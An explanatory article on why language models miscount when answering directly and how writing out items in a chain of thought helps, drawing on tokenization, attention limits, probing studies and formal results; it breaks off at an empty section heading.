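# Counting in Writing: How Language Models Use Chain-of-Thought to Count What They Miscount Unaided

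## What does it mean for a language model to count in writing?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can miscount even a handful of items. The best-known case is the number of r's in "strawberry". Asked for it, a model may immediately and incorrectly reply "2". Or it may first write the word out and number each r as it comes: s, t, r (1), a, w, b, e, r (2), r (3), y. It then correctly answers 3. The model and the information it was given are the same in both cases, and only the text it wrote before the answer differs.

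The first reply is a direct answer, meaning the model gives the count without writing any steps first. The second contains a trace, which is the text a model generates before its final answer. Researchers also call this text a chain of thought, and many products label it "thinking". A trace that lists the items one by one before giving the total is a written enumeration. The numbers in brackets are optional, since a model can also list the letters without them.

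### How a model produces a number

Before a model processes text, a program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are often several letters long or a whole word, and replaces each with its entry number in a fixed vocabulary. The model receives these numbers rather than letters. A reader commenting on *The "Letter Equity Task Force"* (2024), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, reported that OpenAI's tokenizer cuts "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". Other tokenizers cut it in different places, and some have a single token for the whole word.

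The model turns each token into a hidden state, a list of numbers that represents the token at its place in the text. The hidden states pass through a stack of layers, and each layer recomputes them from the output of the layer below. One pass through the whole stack is called a forward pass. Engineers fix the number of layers when they design the model, so a forward pass uses the same number of layers for a hard question as for an easy one.

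Positions in the text exchange information through attention. Each layer has several attention heads. For a given position t, a head computes a weight A(t, s) for every position s up to and including t. The weights are nonnegative and sum to 1. The head takes a weighted average of vectors computed from those positions and adds the result to the hidden state at t. In effect, it copies information from earlier tokens to the current one, mostly from those with large weights.

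After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token and appends it to the text, and the next forward pass starts from the longer text. Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, write this growth as s(1:t) → s(1:t+1) → s(1:t+2), where s(1:t) is the text up to token t.

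When a model answers directly, it has to arrive at the count in the pass that produces the digit. Shan and colleagues enforce this by supplying the word "Total:" themselves, so that the model's next output is the number. Writing out the count for "strawberry" takes a dozen passes or more. The pass that produces "(2)" has the earlier "(1)" in its input, and an attention head can attend to it. Zhang, Cao and You (2024), in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, describe this as a loop in which a hidden state becomes written tokens, which feed the next hidden state. Recurrent networks, an older design, carry their hidden state directly from one time step to the next. Transformers, the design behind most current language models, have no such link, and on this account the written tokens replace it.

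A language model can keep a running count, the number of items met so far, in its hidden states or in the text it writes. Tokenization and the model's fixed depth could both explain why direct answers fail, but experiments are needed to show whether either does.

### Four things to count

Researchers have tested "counting" with tasks that differ more than the shared name suggests, and a result on one task often does not hold for another.

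When a model counts the letters in a word, such as the r's in "strawberry", the items it is counting are not tokens, so a model that counts in writing has to both spell the word and keep a tally. It can spell the word correctly and still get the count wrong. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a viral video in which ChatGPT's voice mode correctly spelled "seventeen" aloud, including all four e's, but still insisted there were three. An OpenAI employee explained that the voice mode was running an older model, GPT-Live-1, and had not passed the question on to a stronger one.

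Items in a list are easier to pick out because commas or line breaks already separate them. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of separation by changing only the punctuation. They gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, random strings of 10 to 20 letters, each an a or a b, and asked for the number of a's. With the letters run together, the model was right 30.1% of the time without written steps and 45.7% with them. With each letter in quotation marks and commas between them, so that every letter became its own token, it was right 50.7% of the time without written steps and 96.8% with them. The change in punctuation increased the benefit of written steps from about 16 percentage points to 46.

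Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, used a stricter kind of list. They presented one letter per turn of a conversation and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. One running total is enough to solve the task. Let x(i) be +1 if the i-th letter is the first target, −1 if it is the second and 0 otherwise. Start from z(0) = 0 and update z(i) = z(i−1) + x(i). The final z is positive if the first target appeared more often and negative if the second did. This is about the simplest running count possible, and a letter's position doesn't affect its weight. Xue and colleagues use the rule as a standard for judging behaviour and do not claim that a model computes it internally.

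The third kind is records scattered through a long text. Shan and colleagues hid between 1 and 20 short "audit records", each giving a city a score, in passages of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens, some of them taken from Paul Graham's essays. The model must find the records as well as count them, so it can get the total wrong by missing a record or counting one twice, even if its arithmetic is correct.

In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) argue that identical repeated symbols, such as a long row of a's separated by commas, are unusually hard to count, even though they look like the easiest case. A model counting city records can write "Lisbon, 4", then find Lisbon again in the text and continue from there. In a row of a's, every item looks the same, so a note written partway through can't be matched to its place in the row. Dai and Fan measure what they call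 counting capacity, the sequence length up to which a model gives the exact count more often than not. The median across 205 models was 50 items.

Whether writing helps a model count depends on what it is counting, as these last two tasks show. Shan and colleagues compared 12 groups of models on scattered records, and a trace raised average accuracy in every group. Dai and Fan tested 77 models on identical symbols with the trace switched on and off, and the median change in counting capacity was zero.

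### From scratchpads to trained traces

Having a model write down its working is an older idea than the strawberry question. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained language models to write intermediate steps in what they called a scratchpad. To add 29 and 57, the model wrote out the columns of long addition and recorded the carry at each step before it gave 86. They trained the models on numbers of up to eight digits, then tested them on numbers of nine and ten digits. Models trained to give the sum directly failed completely on the longer numbers, while models with a scratchpad got some right, and larger models did better.

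Those models needed special training. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got a similar effect from the prompt alone. They placed a few worked examples before the question, eight for most of their arithmetic tests, and large models imitated the format by writing their own steps. The comparison condition, "standard prompting", used examples that went straight from question to answer, so it tested direct answers. One of their tasks involved a small count. A coin starts heads up, one person flips it and another does not, and the worked example counts the flips before naming the side. The gains appeared only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) or more.

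Letter counting became a public joke in the summer of 2024. Language Log's *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* (2024) collected screenshots and press reports from late August. In one exchange, published in Inc., the user spelled out the word and counted three r's, but ChatGPT still answered two. A reader noted that the same kind of system got "raspberry" and "loganberry" right. By December, OpenAI's chatbot answered correctly when another reader asked for "instances of the letter R" in the word, but still answered two when he asked how many Rs were "in strawberry". A single famous word is a poor test of counting, whether the model gets it right or wrong, because the answer may have appeared in its training text.

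OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (12 September 2024) introduced o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward) to produce a long chain of thought before it answers. The online publication Every reported that o1 got the strawberry question right. OpenAI hid o1's raw trace and showed users a summary written by the model. A user who sees only a "3" may therefore be looking at the end of a trace that listed every letter, so a study of direct answers has to make sure that the model produced no hidden text.

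Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, first dealt with the problem by giving Claude instructions. Anthropic's *System Prompts* publishes the instructions Claude receives at the start of each conversation in the company's apps. The version of 9 September 2024 doesn't mention counting. In the version of 22 October, Anthropic added that Claude can count words, letters and characters accurately only if it writes a number tag after each one. For a large amount of text, Claude was to offer an approximation and explain that an exact count would require copying out every item. In a later prompt, Anthropic told Claude to number the items before answering.

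Breunig (2025), in *Claude's System Prompt Changes Reveal Anthropic's Priorities*, compared the prompts for Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 and found that the instruction on counting had been removed, but Claude 4 still got "strawberry" right. He inferred that Anthropic had trained the model to count step by step. That is plausible, but he could not see the training, and a memorized answer to such a well-known question would look the same.

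Many recent models can answer with or without the trace. Qwen3 and Gemma-4, the two families that Shan and colleagues studied most closely, have a switch that turns the trace on or off without changing the model's parameters. Researchers can therefore ask one model the same question with the trace on and with it off, then compare the replies. Shan and colleagues also switched the trace off and instructed the model to list the records as unnumbered bullet points. A model can thus write out an enumeration because it was trained to or because the prompt asked it to, and the two may not work the same way.

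### Writing a count and running code

A model with access to other software can also use it to get the number. In a December 2024 example from Language Log, the blogger asked ChatGPT how many times the letter e occurs in the first sentence of the American Declaration of Independence. ChatGPT went through the sentence word by word, giving a count for each, but it left some words out and gave "becomes" three e's and "powers" none. It reported a total of 56, although its own counts added up to 55 and the correct answer is 50. When the blogger asked again, ChatGPT gave 50 and supplied a few lines of Python code that count the letter correctly.

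The word-by-word list is a written enumeration, though a bad one. The Python program instead leaves the counting to the Python interpreter, which goes through the characters without using tokens. This is the better method for many practical purposes, and a correct total is evidence that the model can recognize a counting problem and write suitable code for it, but it isn't evidence that the model can count. The relevant evidence here comes from models that had to produce the count themselves.

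Nye and colleagues also trained models to work out what a Python program would do by writing down each line as it would execute, along with the value of every variable at that point. The models did this in text, without running an interpreter, so it belongs with written enumeration even though it involves code.

### Skill or procedure?

The correct 3 has two possible interpretations. On one reading, the model has acquired a counting skill. Training has left a general ability to count in its parameters, and the model exercises that ability on the page, much as a person who needs paper for long division still knows how to divide. On the other reading, the model has learned to continue a list. At each small, local step, it copies the next letter or writes the number that follows the last one. The running count exists only in the text, so removing the text leaves no counter. The survey *Complex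 Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the vocabulary of this second reading when it describes scratchpads as a way to offload multi-step computation into observable tokens.

Both readings predict that the model will get "strawberry" right, but their predictions differ for harder cases, such as unfamiliar items or much longer lists. Working out which results would favour which reading takes some care.

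Xue and colleagues ask a narrower question that experiments can test more directly. Under their construction hypothesis, the trace creates a count that did not exist when the model had only read the input. Under their readout hypothesis, the hidden states already contain the count, and the trace helps the model use it in its answer. If readout is correct, a model can get a direct answer wrong even when its hidden states contain the right number, which makes the skill reading easier to defend. If construction is correct, it is less clear whether the model is following a general method that works for any items or only reproducing a format it has seen many times.

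## Why do models miscount when they answer at once?

A model that answers at once may miscount because its tokens don't show it the units it has to count, because one forward pass is too limited to compute an exact count, or because it produces the wrong digit even though its hidden states contain the right count. More than one of these explanations can be true, but they differ in which lists should be hard and in what the hidden states should contain.

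### Do tokens hide the letters?

Tokenization is the usual explanation for why models miscount the r's in "strawberry". If a model receives "berry" as a single entry number, that number doesn't directly show that the token contains two r's. The model may still have learned this during training, for example from text that spells words out. Researchers can check by training a probe, a simple classifier or regression that reads a quantity from the model's hidden states.

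*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) probed Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters for letter counts. When the models had to say in one forward pass whether a letter occurred once, twice or three times in a word, most scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen and Gemma models mostly answered "1", while Llama models spread their answers almost evenly. The probes were far more accurate. In the early layers of Qwen2.5-3B, a probe on a single token could identify how often a given letter occurred in it with more than 90% accuracy. At the last token of the word, where the count has to cover all the word's tokens, accuracy was still above 80%. It fell below 80% at the position where the model produces its answer. The test words and tokens were not in the probes' training data, so memorization can't explain the result. Some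 information about the count was lost before the answer, but much more remained than the models' answers would suggest.

Tokenization could also cause miscounts in lists by splitting each item into pieces. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) tested this on seven open models in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*. They gave every model the same 1,300 prompts, each asking for the number of items in a bracketed list as a single integer. The lists had 3 to 15 items and covered five kinds of item, with 20 lists for each kind and length. In Qwen's tokenizer, a list of 11 common words came to 11 tokens and a list of 11 random strings came to 49. All seven models still counted the random strings more accurately than the common words, by 7 to 24 percentage points. This is evidence against the simple idea that more tokens mean more errors, but it doesn't isolate tokenization, because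 random strings are also more distinctive than everyday nouns, which may have helped.

Models also miscount when tokenization cannot be the cause. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked five small models how many times "apple" appeared in a list of ten apples. Each "apple" was one token, but three of the five models answered incorrectly.

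Tokenization still makes some difference. When Zhang and colleagues punctuated their strings so that every letter became its own token, GPT-4o mini's direct answers improved, but about half were still wrong.

### What one forward pass can compute

Attention takes averages, and an average is an awkward way to represent a count. Suppose a head attends equally to n items and copies a 1 from each target and a 0 from everything else. If k items are targets, its output is

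(1 × k + 0 × (n − k)) / n = k/n.

In a list of n items, each additional target raises the output by 1/n. With 10 items, going from 6 targets to 7 raises the output from 0.6 to 0.7, but with 1,000 items, going from 600 to 601 raises it only from 0.600 to 0.601. Many models compute in bfloat16, a low-precision format whose neighbouring values between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.004 apart, so a single number in that format cannot reliably represent the difference between 600 targets and 601. A model could avoid this problem by spreading the count over many numbers, but it would have to learn to do so.

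The average also loses the length of the list. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai et al., 2024) illustrates this with a repeated sequence. "a a b" contains two a's and "a a b a a b" contains four, but the proportion of a's is two thirds in both. A layer that only averages, with no information about position, gives the same output for both. To recover the count k from the proportion k/n, the model has to multiply by the length n, so it needs some representation of the length. *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero et al., 2024) notes that many models encode the distances between tokens rather than their absolute positions, which makes the length harder to recover.

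Yehudai and colleagues also derive a condition on the size of the model. Let d be the number of values in the vector that represents a token, and m the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The task is to count how often the last token of a sequence occurs in that sequence. If d ≥ m, each token in the vocabulary can have a vector with a 1 in its own coordinate and 0 everywhere else. Averaging the vectors in a sequence gives a histogram of its tokens. The feed-forward network, the part of each layer that processes each position separately, then looks up the right coordinate. One layer with one attention head is enough to count perfectly this way.

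If the embedding dimension d is smaller than the vocabulary size m, the token vectors must overlap, so each occurrence of one token adds a little to the count of another. Once m is at least 2d, some inputs produce an error that grows at least as fast as the square root of the sequence length n. A model can instead attend only to copies of the token it is counting. With c copies, each gets a weight of about 1/c, and the feed-forward network has to turn 1/c into c. This works for a much smaller d, but the width of the feed-forward network must grow in proportion to n, so a model of fixed size can count this way only up to some length. *Understanding Counting in Small Transformers* (2024) describes a related trade-off. A small feed-forward network is enough if attention compares tokens, but if attention mixes them regardless of content, the network must be large enough to memorize a lookup table.

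Qwen3-8B, an open model, represents each token with 4,096 coordinates and has a vocabulary of about 152,000, so it is well inside the d < m case. It is less clear how much this matters for an ordinary list, which contains few distinct tokens. When Yehudai and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch, accuracy fell as the vocabulary grew, but a larger d delayed the decline. They also gave four pretrained models arrays of up to 30 numbers, with only two, four or eight distinct values, and required an immediate answer. Errors still grew with length, though less in the two models whose training had emphasized code, mathematics or logic. A shortage of coordinates probably doesn't explain the growth in errors, since these models have thousands.

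Barbero and colleagues describe another bottleneck, called over-squashing. The next token depends on the hidden state at the last position, so information about every item has to end up in that one vector. It can get there by many paths, moving to a later position in one layer and staying put in the next. Multiplying the attention weights along a path, with some adjustment for normalization, gives the path's contribution. The influence of item i on the final state y is then bounded by

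‖∂y/∂v(i)‖ ≤ C × (sum over all paths from i of the product of weights),

where v(i) is the item's initial vector and C is a constant. Items near the start have more paths to the end than items near the finish, so the architecture can give items unequal influence when an exact count needs them all to matter equally. This is only an upper bound, and the derivation treats the attention weights as fixed. It shows how information could get lost, but not that a given model loses it.

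The same paper also shows that if positional information fades with distance, a row of n ones and a row of n + 1 ones lead to final hidden states that grow closer as n increases. Barbero and colleagues found that in Gemma 7B the difference came close to the limit of numerical precision at around 50 ones. When two rows have the same final state, the model must give them the same answer. The paper also reports that Gemini 1.5, a leading model in 2024, often answered "100" for longer rows, which looks more like an estimate than a count.

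These arguments explain why direct counting should break down on long inputs, but not why models make errors on ten or eleven items. Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B counted Venkatesh's ten apples correctly in a direct answer, and they have the same basic architecture as the three models that failed.

### Counts that do not reach the answer

Ait Hou and colleagues found that models miscount short lists in different ways, and that accuracy does not always fall steadily as lists grow. Qwen2.5-32B correctly counted every list of 10 common words but only 5% of those with 11, for which it usually answered 12. Its accuracy recovered to 75% at 12 words, but it got none of the 15-word lists right. Llama 3.1 70B's wrong answers were almost always too low, while OLMo 2 32B repeatedly gave the same few middling numbers. Attention becoming less precise on longer lists would not by itself explain these results,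 because it should reduce accuracy steadily and in much the same way in every model.

The researchers then probed the last layer at the answer position, using a larger set of 520 common-word lists. The final column of the table shows how often the probe recovered the true count on lists the model had miscounted. With shuffled labels, a probe was right about 7% of the time.

| Model | Accuracy, common words | Accuracy, random strings | Typical error | Probe right when the model was wrong |
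|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 58% | 77% | odd count becomes a nearby even number | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70% | 92% | odd count becomes a nearby even number | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86% | 93% | weaker version of the same pattern | 86% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 45% | 70% | odd count becomes a nearby even number | 93% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 38% | 46% | odd count becomes a nearby even number | 90% |
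| OLMo 2 32B | 30% | 45% | a few mid-sized numbers | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 54% | too low | 96% |

R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a Qwen model with additional training on reasoning traces, does not belong in a comparison of direct answers. Ait Hou and colleagues ran it with reasoning enabled and took the first integer after its trace, so its miscounts came after reasoning. Without it, the range is still 85% to 96%.

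If the count is in the hidden states, something must happen to it later. Datta and colleagues used the logit lens to find where. This technique feeds the hidden state from an intermediate layer into the model's output stage to show what the model would answer at that point. On words the models got wrong, the last layers moved probability from the right digit to the wrong one. In Qwen2.5-3B, components in the last two layers together moved about 21 percentage points. In Llama 3.2 3B, the shift came mainly from the final feed-forward network, which moved about 7.5 points. Datta and colleagues call this suppression, and they found similar patterns in larger and instruction-tuned models. At least for Qwen, which answers "1" to nearly everything, there may be a simpler explanation: the model may default to "1" whenever too little usable evidence reaches the last position.

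Venkatesh found a similar late change with repeated words. Llama 3.2 1B answered "8" for ten apples. A probe could read the correct count from almost every layer, but the logit lens showed a feed-forward network near the end of the model changing the leading number to 8. Venkatesh concluded that this network overwrites a correct count. Yet the leading number just before the network was 12, and it was 12 for every length tested from 8 to 15. Switching the network off (ablation) did not bring back the right answer either. The model still answered 8 for lists of 9 to 11 words, and it answered 16 for lists of 12 and 15. The network clearly affects which wrong answer this model gives, but there is little sign that it overwrites a correct one. The larger Llama 3.2 3B fits the overwriting account better. Replacing the output of the corresponding network with an average from other prompts gave correct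 answers for 8, 9 and 11 words, and changed the answer for 10 words from 14 to 11.

*The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) gives a geometric explanation of how a count could be present in a model's hidden state without affecting its answer. At the output stage, the score of digit j is the dot product u(j)·h, where h is the final hidden state and u(j) is a fixed vector for that digit. A linear probe estimates the count as w·h + b, where w is a learned direction. If w has length 1, moving h a distance δ along w raises the probe's estimate by δ and changes the score of digit j by δ × u(j)·w. When w and u(j) are perpendicular, the digit's score stays the same even though the probe's estimate changes.

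In Qwen3-8B, Garcia's probes predicted counts almost perfectly (R² above 0.99). But the cosine between the count direction and the number vectors never exceeded 0.032 in absolute value, about what random directions would give. In *The Unembedding Bottleneck*, Sunnam, Magazine and colleagues likewise trace errors on single-digit counts to the readout stage.

Garcia then tried two repairs. Retraining only the output vectors for the digits 1 to 9 raised accuracy on counting animals in a passage from 13.7% to 60.7% when the model had to choose among those nine digits. When it could write any token, the same repair scored 0%, because spaces, line breaks and other tokens outscored the digits. A small retrained adjustment to the attention layers reached 83.1% even when the model could write any token. This suggests that the output vectors are only part of the problem, and that information also has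 to reach the last position in a usable form. But the second repair involved training on counting examples, so it may have taught the model something new as well as helping it output a count it already had. The baseline is also uncertain, because the unmodified Qwen3-8B scored anywhere from 0.1% to 38.8% on animal counting, depending on the prompt format and how many tokens it could write.

### Readable counts and used counts

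A probe is trained on the correct answers, and it will use anything in the hidden states that correlates with them. Venkatesh's probe for repeated words was trained on 13 prompts that differed only in the number of words, from 3 to 15. Since each word was one token, the count always equalled the position of the last token minus a constant. The probe would therefore score perfectly even if the model had registered only the prompt's length and counted nothing. The common-word lists in Ait Hou and colleagues' probe test seem to have the same weakness, because each word in their examples is also one token. Garcia's passages are better because they vary in length, in spacing and in the number of other animals mentioned.

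Ait Hou and colleagues fitted a probe for Qwen2.5-32B on lists of 3 to 10 words and tested it on lists of 11 to 15. It predicted about 10 for all of them and was never right. A general running count would have continued past the lengths the probe was trained on, but what the probe had found did not. They also trained probes to predict each model's answer. On the lists that the models got wrong, these probes recovered the answer only 40% to 76% of the time, less often than the probes trained on the true count recovered that count. Since a model's answer has to come from its hidden states, how easily a probe can read a number is a poor guide to how much the answer depends on that number.

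A more direct test is to change the hidden state and see how the answer changes. Ait Hou and colleagues pushed hidden states away from the wrong count and towards the right one. At best, this corrected between 28% and 43% of the odd-length errors in the three models they tried. It also reduced Gemma 2 27B's accuracy from 100% to 35% on a sample of lists that the model had originally counted correctly. The hidden states therefore influence the answer, but they did not simply contain a correct count that a push could bring out.

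In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found that a model can keep and use a count without writing anything down. They studied Anthropic's production model Claude 3.5 Haiku on text with a fixed line width, such as old emails and source code. To predict where a line will break, the model has to track how many characters the line already contains, although its input is tokens of varying length. Several attention heads in the first two layers compute this number together. They start from a rough estimate, the number of tokens since the last line break times an average of about four characters, and correct it for long and short tokens. Later heads compare the total with the length of earlier lines to find how much room is left, and the model combines that with the length of the word it is about to write.

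Interventions provide evidence that the model uses this count. Gurnee and colleagues located the count in a six-dimensional part of the hidden state. Removing that part hurt predictions substantially only where the next token was a line break. Replacing it with the average pattern for a different character count changed whether the model broke the line. The researchers also warn that a probe can predict the count well without showing how the model represents it. A straight-line fit predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985, but the model represents the count along a curve that twists through several dimensions.

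A model can count in its hidden states, including across token boundaries, when its training text gives it constant practice. But the count is approximate. Probes after the early layers were off by about five characters on a scale that ran to 150, which is too imprecise to tell two r's from three. The count is also easy to disrupt. In code-comparison files, the string "@@" marks a place where a line's character count may need to restart. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into ordinary prose without changing the line's length, attention heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attended to the "@@", and the model no longer predicted the line break correctly.

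## Why should writing the items out help?

Counting in writing is a simple algorithm. It keeps the same kind of running total as Xue and colleagues' two-letter task, starting from z(0) = 0, except that x(i) is now 1 if item i is a target and 0 if it is not:

z(i) = z(i−1) + x(i).

After the last of n items, the running total z(n) is the count. Each update uses only the previous total and one new item, so a model that writes down each total never has to process the whole list at once.

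But the formula leaves out most of the work. To count the a's in "aababaa", an example from Zhang and colleagues, a model might write "a 1, a 2, b 2, a 3, b 3, a 4, a 5. Total: 5". Producing this requires six operations.

| Operation | What the model has to do | Where it happens in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Separate the units | Get seven letters out of tokens that may each hold several | Each letter appears on its own |
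| Find the next unit | Keep its place, without skipping or repeating a letter | The choice of each letter |
| Test it | Compare the letter with the target to get x(i) | Nothing written; the pass that writes the number includes the test |
| Update the count | Add x(i) to z(i−1) | The number after each letter |
| Notice the end | Stop after the seventh letter | "Total" in place of an eighth letter |
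| Report the total | Copy z(7) | The final 5 |

Traces can vary in how many of these operations they spell out. In the traces that Zhang and colleagues collected, GPT-4o mini also wrote out the test: "It matches 'a', so increment the counter to 2." Some traces also numbered each character, which records the model's place in the string. In the short trace above, "a 4" doesn't show that this is the sixth letter, so the model has to work that out from the number of entries so far.

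### Reading back a result

In a forward pass, results only move up through the layers. Suppose a model with 36 layers has worked out by layer 30 that it has seen three a's. Only the six layers above can use that result, whether at this position or a later one. Once the model writes "3", the number enters the next pass at the bottom, and all 36 layers can use it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, describe this as resetting the depth of an intermediate result to zero. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, say it increases the model's "effective depth" in proportion to the length of the trace. A direct answer gets 36 layers of sequential computation, while the 14 letters and numbers in the trace above allow up to 14 × 36 = 504 layers.

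Extra tokens help only if they contain useful information. Li and colleagues cite a test by Wei and colleagues in which models wrote a row of dots before answering and did no better than when they answered directly. Counting is well suited to writing because the intermediate result is a single number, which fits in a token or two.

### What the theorems prove

Formal work on chain of thought asks what a transformer could compute with the best possible parameters. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, give a construction that closely resembles written counting. They start from a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that reads a string one symbol at a time. When it reads symbol s(k) in state q(k−1), it moves to state

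q(k) = δ(q(k−1), s(k)),

where δ is a fixed table of transitions. If the states are the numbers from 0 to some maximum and δ adds 1 for every a, this is the counting update again. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer can run any such machine by writing one state per step, using n + 1 steps for n symbols.

The difficult part of the proof is finding the next symbol. Attention computes averages, so the model obtains its place in the input and its place in the trace as fractions such as 1/k. To compare places, the construction uses a vector φ(x, y), which is (x, y, −x, −y) rescaled to length 1. Multiplying x and y by the same positive factor leaves φ unchanged, and the dot product φ(q, 1)·φ(k, 1) equals 1 only when q = k. An attention head can therefore pick out the k-th input symbol at the k-th written step. A feed-forward network then looks up the new state in δ, and the model writes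 it.

A second theorem removes the fixed maximum. It shows that a transformer can imitate t steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing t tokens and then the output. Both proofs assume attention heads that divide all their weight equally among the best-matching positions, numerical precision that grows with the logarithm of the text's length, and a slightly non-standard normalization step.

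Feng and colleagues prove that a transformer of fixed depth cannot directly evaluate arithmetic expressions modulo a prime number at all lengths unless its size grows faster than any polynomial in the length. This result assumes that the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, which is widely believed but unproved. They also prove that five layers with five heads each are enough if the transformer writes out the working. Li and colleagues prove more generally that if a circuit with T logic gates solves a problem, a transformer can solve it by writing on the order of T tokens, one for each gate's output. But their definition allows a different network for every input length, so the theorem doesn't show that one model can handle lists of all lengths.

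These theorems prove only that some setting of the parameters carries out the procedure, not that training finds that setting or that GPT or Claude follows the procedure when it writes a count. Merrill and Sabharwal make the same point about their own constructions, and Feng and colleagues' theory does not cover generalization.

The theorems also don't show that counting requires written steps. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve using majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. Adding constant inputs turns a majority gate into a test for "at least k targets", and a circuit can run that test for every k at the same time, so counting is not inherently sequential. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) report in their survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, that transformers without chain of thought can compute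 everything in TC⁰ if their precision grows logarithmically and their hidden states polynomially with the input length. Li and colleagues prove that with fixed precision, direct answers must eventually fail even at telling an odd count from an even one as inputs get longer, but the proof doesn't give a length at which this happens.

The better argument for writing may be that the step-by-step method is easier to learn. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) note that transformers seem to need scratchpads in practice even for parity (whether a count is odd or even), which lies in TC⁰. Li and colleagues trained small transformers on a related task, adding numbers modulo 7. Some models wrote the partial sums and could read them back. Others received the same partial sums as training labels but could not read them back.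 With few layers, the models without written sums did well on moderately long sequences, but those with written sums did much better, especially on long ones. The extra information in the training data therefore does not fully explain the benefit of writing.

*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) mathematically analyses the training of a simplified transformer whose attention has to learn which positions matter at each step. The transformer then builds up the parity of k bits from partial results in at most k − 1 steps. This setting is far from a production chatbot, and Kolaitis and Sengupta call relating formal results to real trained models a central challenge for the field.

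### Tokens and separators

Zhang and colleagues argue that chain of thought is enough for counting under ideal conditions. They say the written counter serves the same purpose as a recurrent network's hidden state, so a model can count a list of any length if it can keep writing indefinitely and writes the right number at every step. This argument is sound, but their claim that membership of TC⁰ prevents transformers from counting directly is too strong, since TC⁰ includes counting. They acknowledge that transformers with hand-set weights can count directly, and argue more convincingly that ordinary training has not found such weights.

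The ideal conditions include what Zhang and colleagues call token awareness: the model has learned which letters a token contains. A model that hasn't learned how many a's are in the token "abaa" can miscount even if it adds perfectly. They tested this with their strings of a's and b's, in the run-together and quoted formats and in two others that separate the letters with spaces or commas. In those two, the separator often merges with a letter into one token.

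The experiments used GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both models from 2024, with tools disabled. For the written counts, the models were prompted to go through the string and keep a counter. The table shows how accurately they counted a's in 1,000 strings from each length range.

| Format | GPT-4o mini, 20–30 letters, direct | GPT-4o mini, 20–30, written | GPT-4o mini, 30–40, direct | GPT-4o mini, 30–40, written | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 30–40, written |
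|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters run together | 15.1% | 9.1% | 6.4% | 2.0% | 50.6% |
| Spaces | 16.1% | 24.9% | 7.5% | 10.9% | 76.1% |
| Commas | 19.4% | 38.6% | 10.2% | 28.1% | 91.4% |
| Quotation marks and commas | 15.8% | 81.6% | 7.9% | 56.1% | 87.3% |

Separating the letters helped GPT-4o mini far more when it counted in writing than when it answered directly. At 30 to 40 letters, separating them with quotation marks instead of running them together raised accuracy by 54 percentage points for written counts and by less than 2 for direct answers. We would expect this if a written count can take separate letters one at a time, while a direct answer still has to combine them all in one pass.

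Zhang and colleagues' results include exceptions to their claim that chain of thought helped in all cases. For example, it made counts of a's less accurate on run-together strings of more than 20 letters. One of their sample traces shows how this can happen. GPT-4o mini was given a 20-letter string with six a's but listed only five of them. It increased its counter correctly at each a it listed, so it reported 5.

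Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better on run-together letters, so some models can partly overcome the problem of merged tokens. It also did slightly better with commas than with quotation marks. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the quotation marks led to longer traces, in which the model was more likely to make a mistake.

Accuracy also depended on which steps the model wrote out. On the quoted strings of 30 to 40 letters, GPT-4o mini counted the a's correctly 34.9% of the time when the prompt only asked it to think step by step, and 56.1% of the time when the prompt asked for a counter. Without that instruction, a model might record whether each letter matched but not keep a running total.

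In a further test, the model counted each of four letters in quoted strings of 80 to 100 letters. It was generally more accurate for rarer letters, with 61.6% of counts correct for z and 51.9% for e. The update rule is the same for every letter, so this difference must come from how the model finds or recognizes the letters. Zhang and colleagues suggest that common letters have more associations that interfere with attention, but they did not test this.

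Separators can also affect a count for reasons unrelated to tokenization. Venkatesh found that Llama 3.2 3B gave 14 for ten apples separated by spaces, even though each "apple" was already a single token, but correctly gave 10 when commas, line breaks or vertical bars separated them. Commas made the smaller Llama 3.2 1B worse on a list of ten different words, changing a correct 10 to 14. Both models answered directly, so these results don't explain GPT-4o mini's large gains from counting in writing, but they show that not every effect of punctuation is evidence about tokens. The same caution applies to *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs* (2025), which extends the tokenization argument to other symbolic and arithmetic tasks.

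### Numbers, tally marks and plain lists

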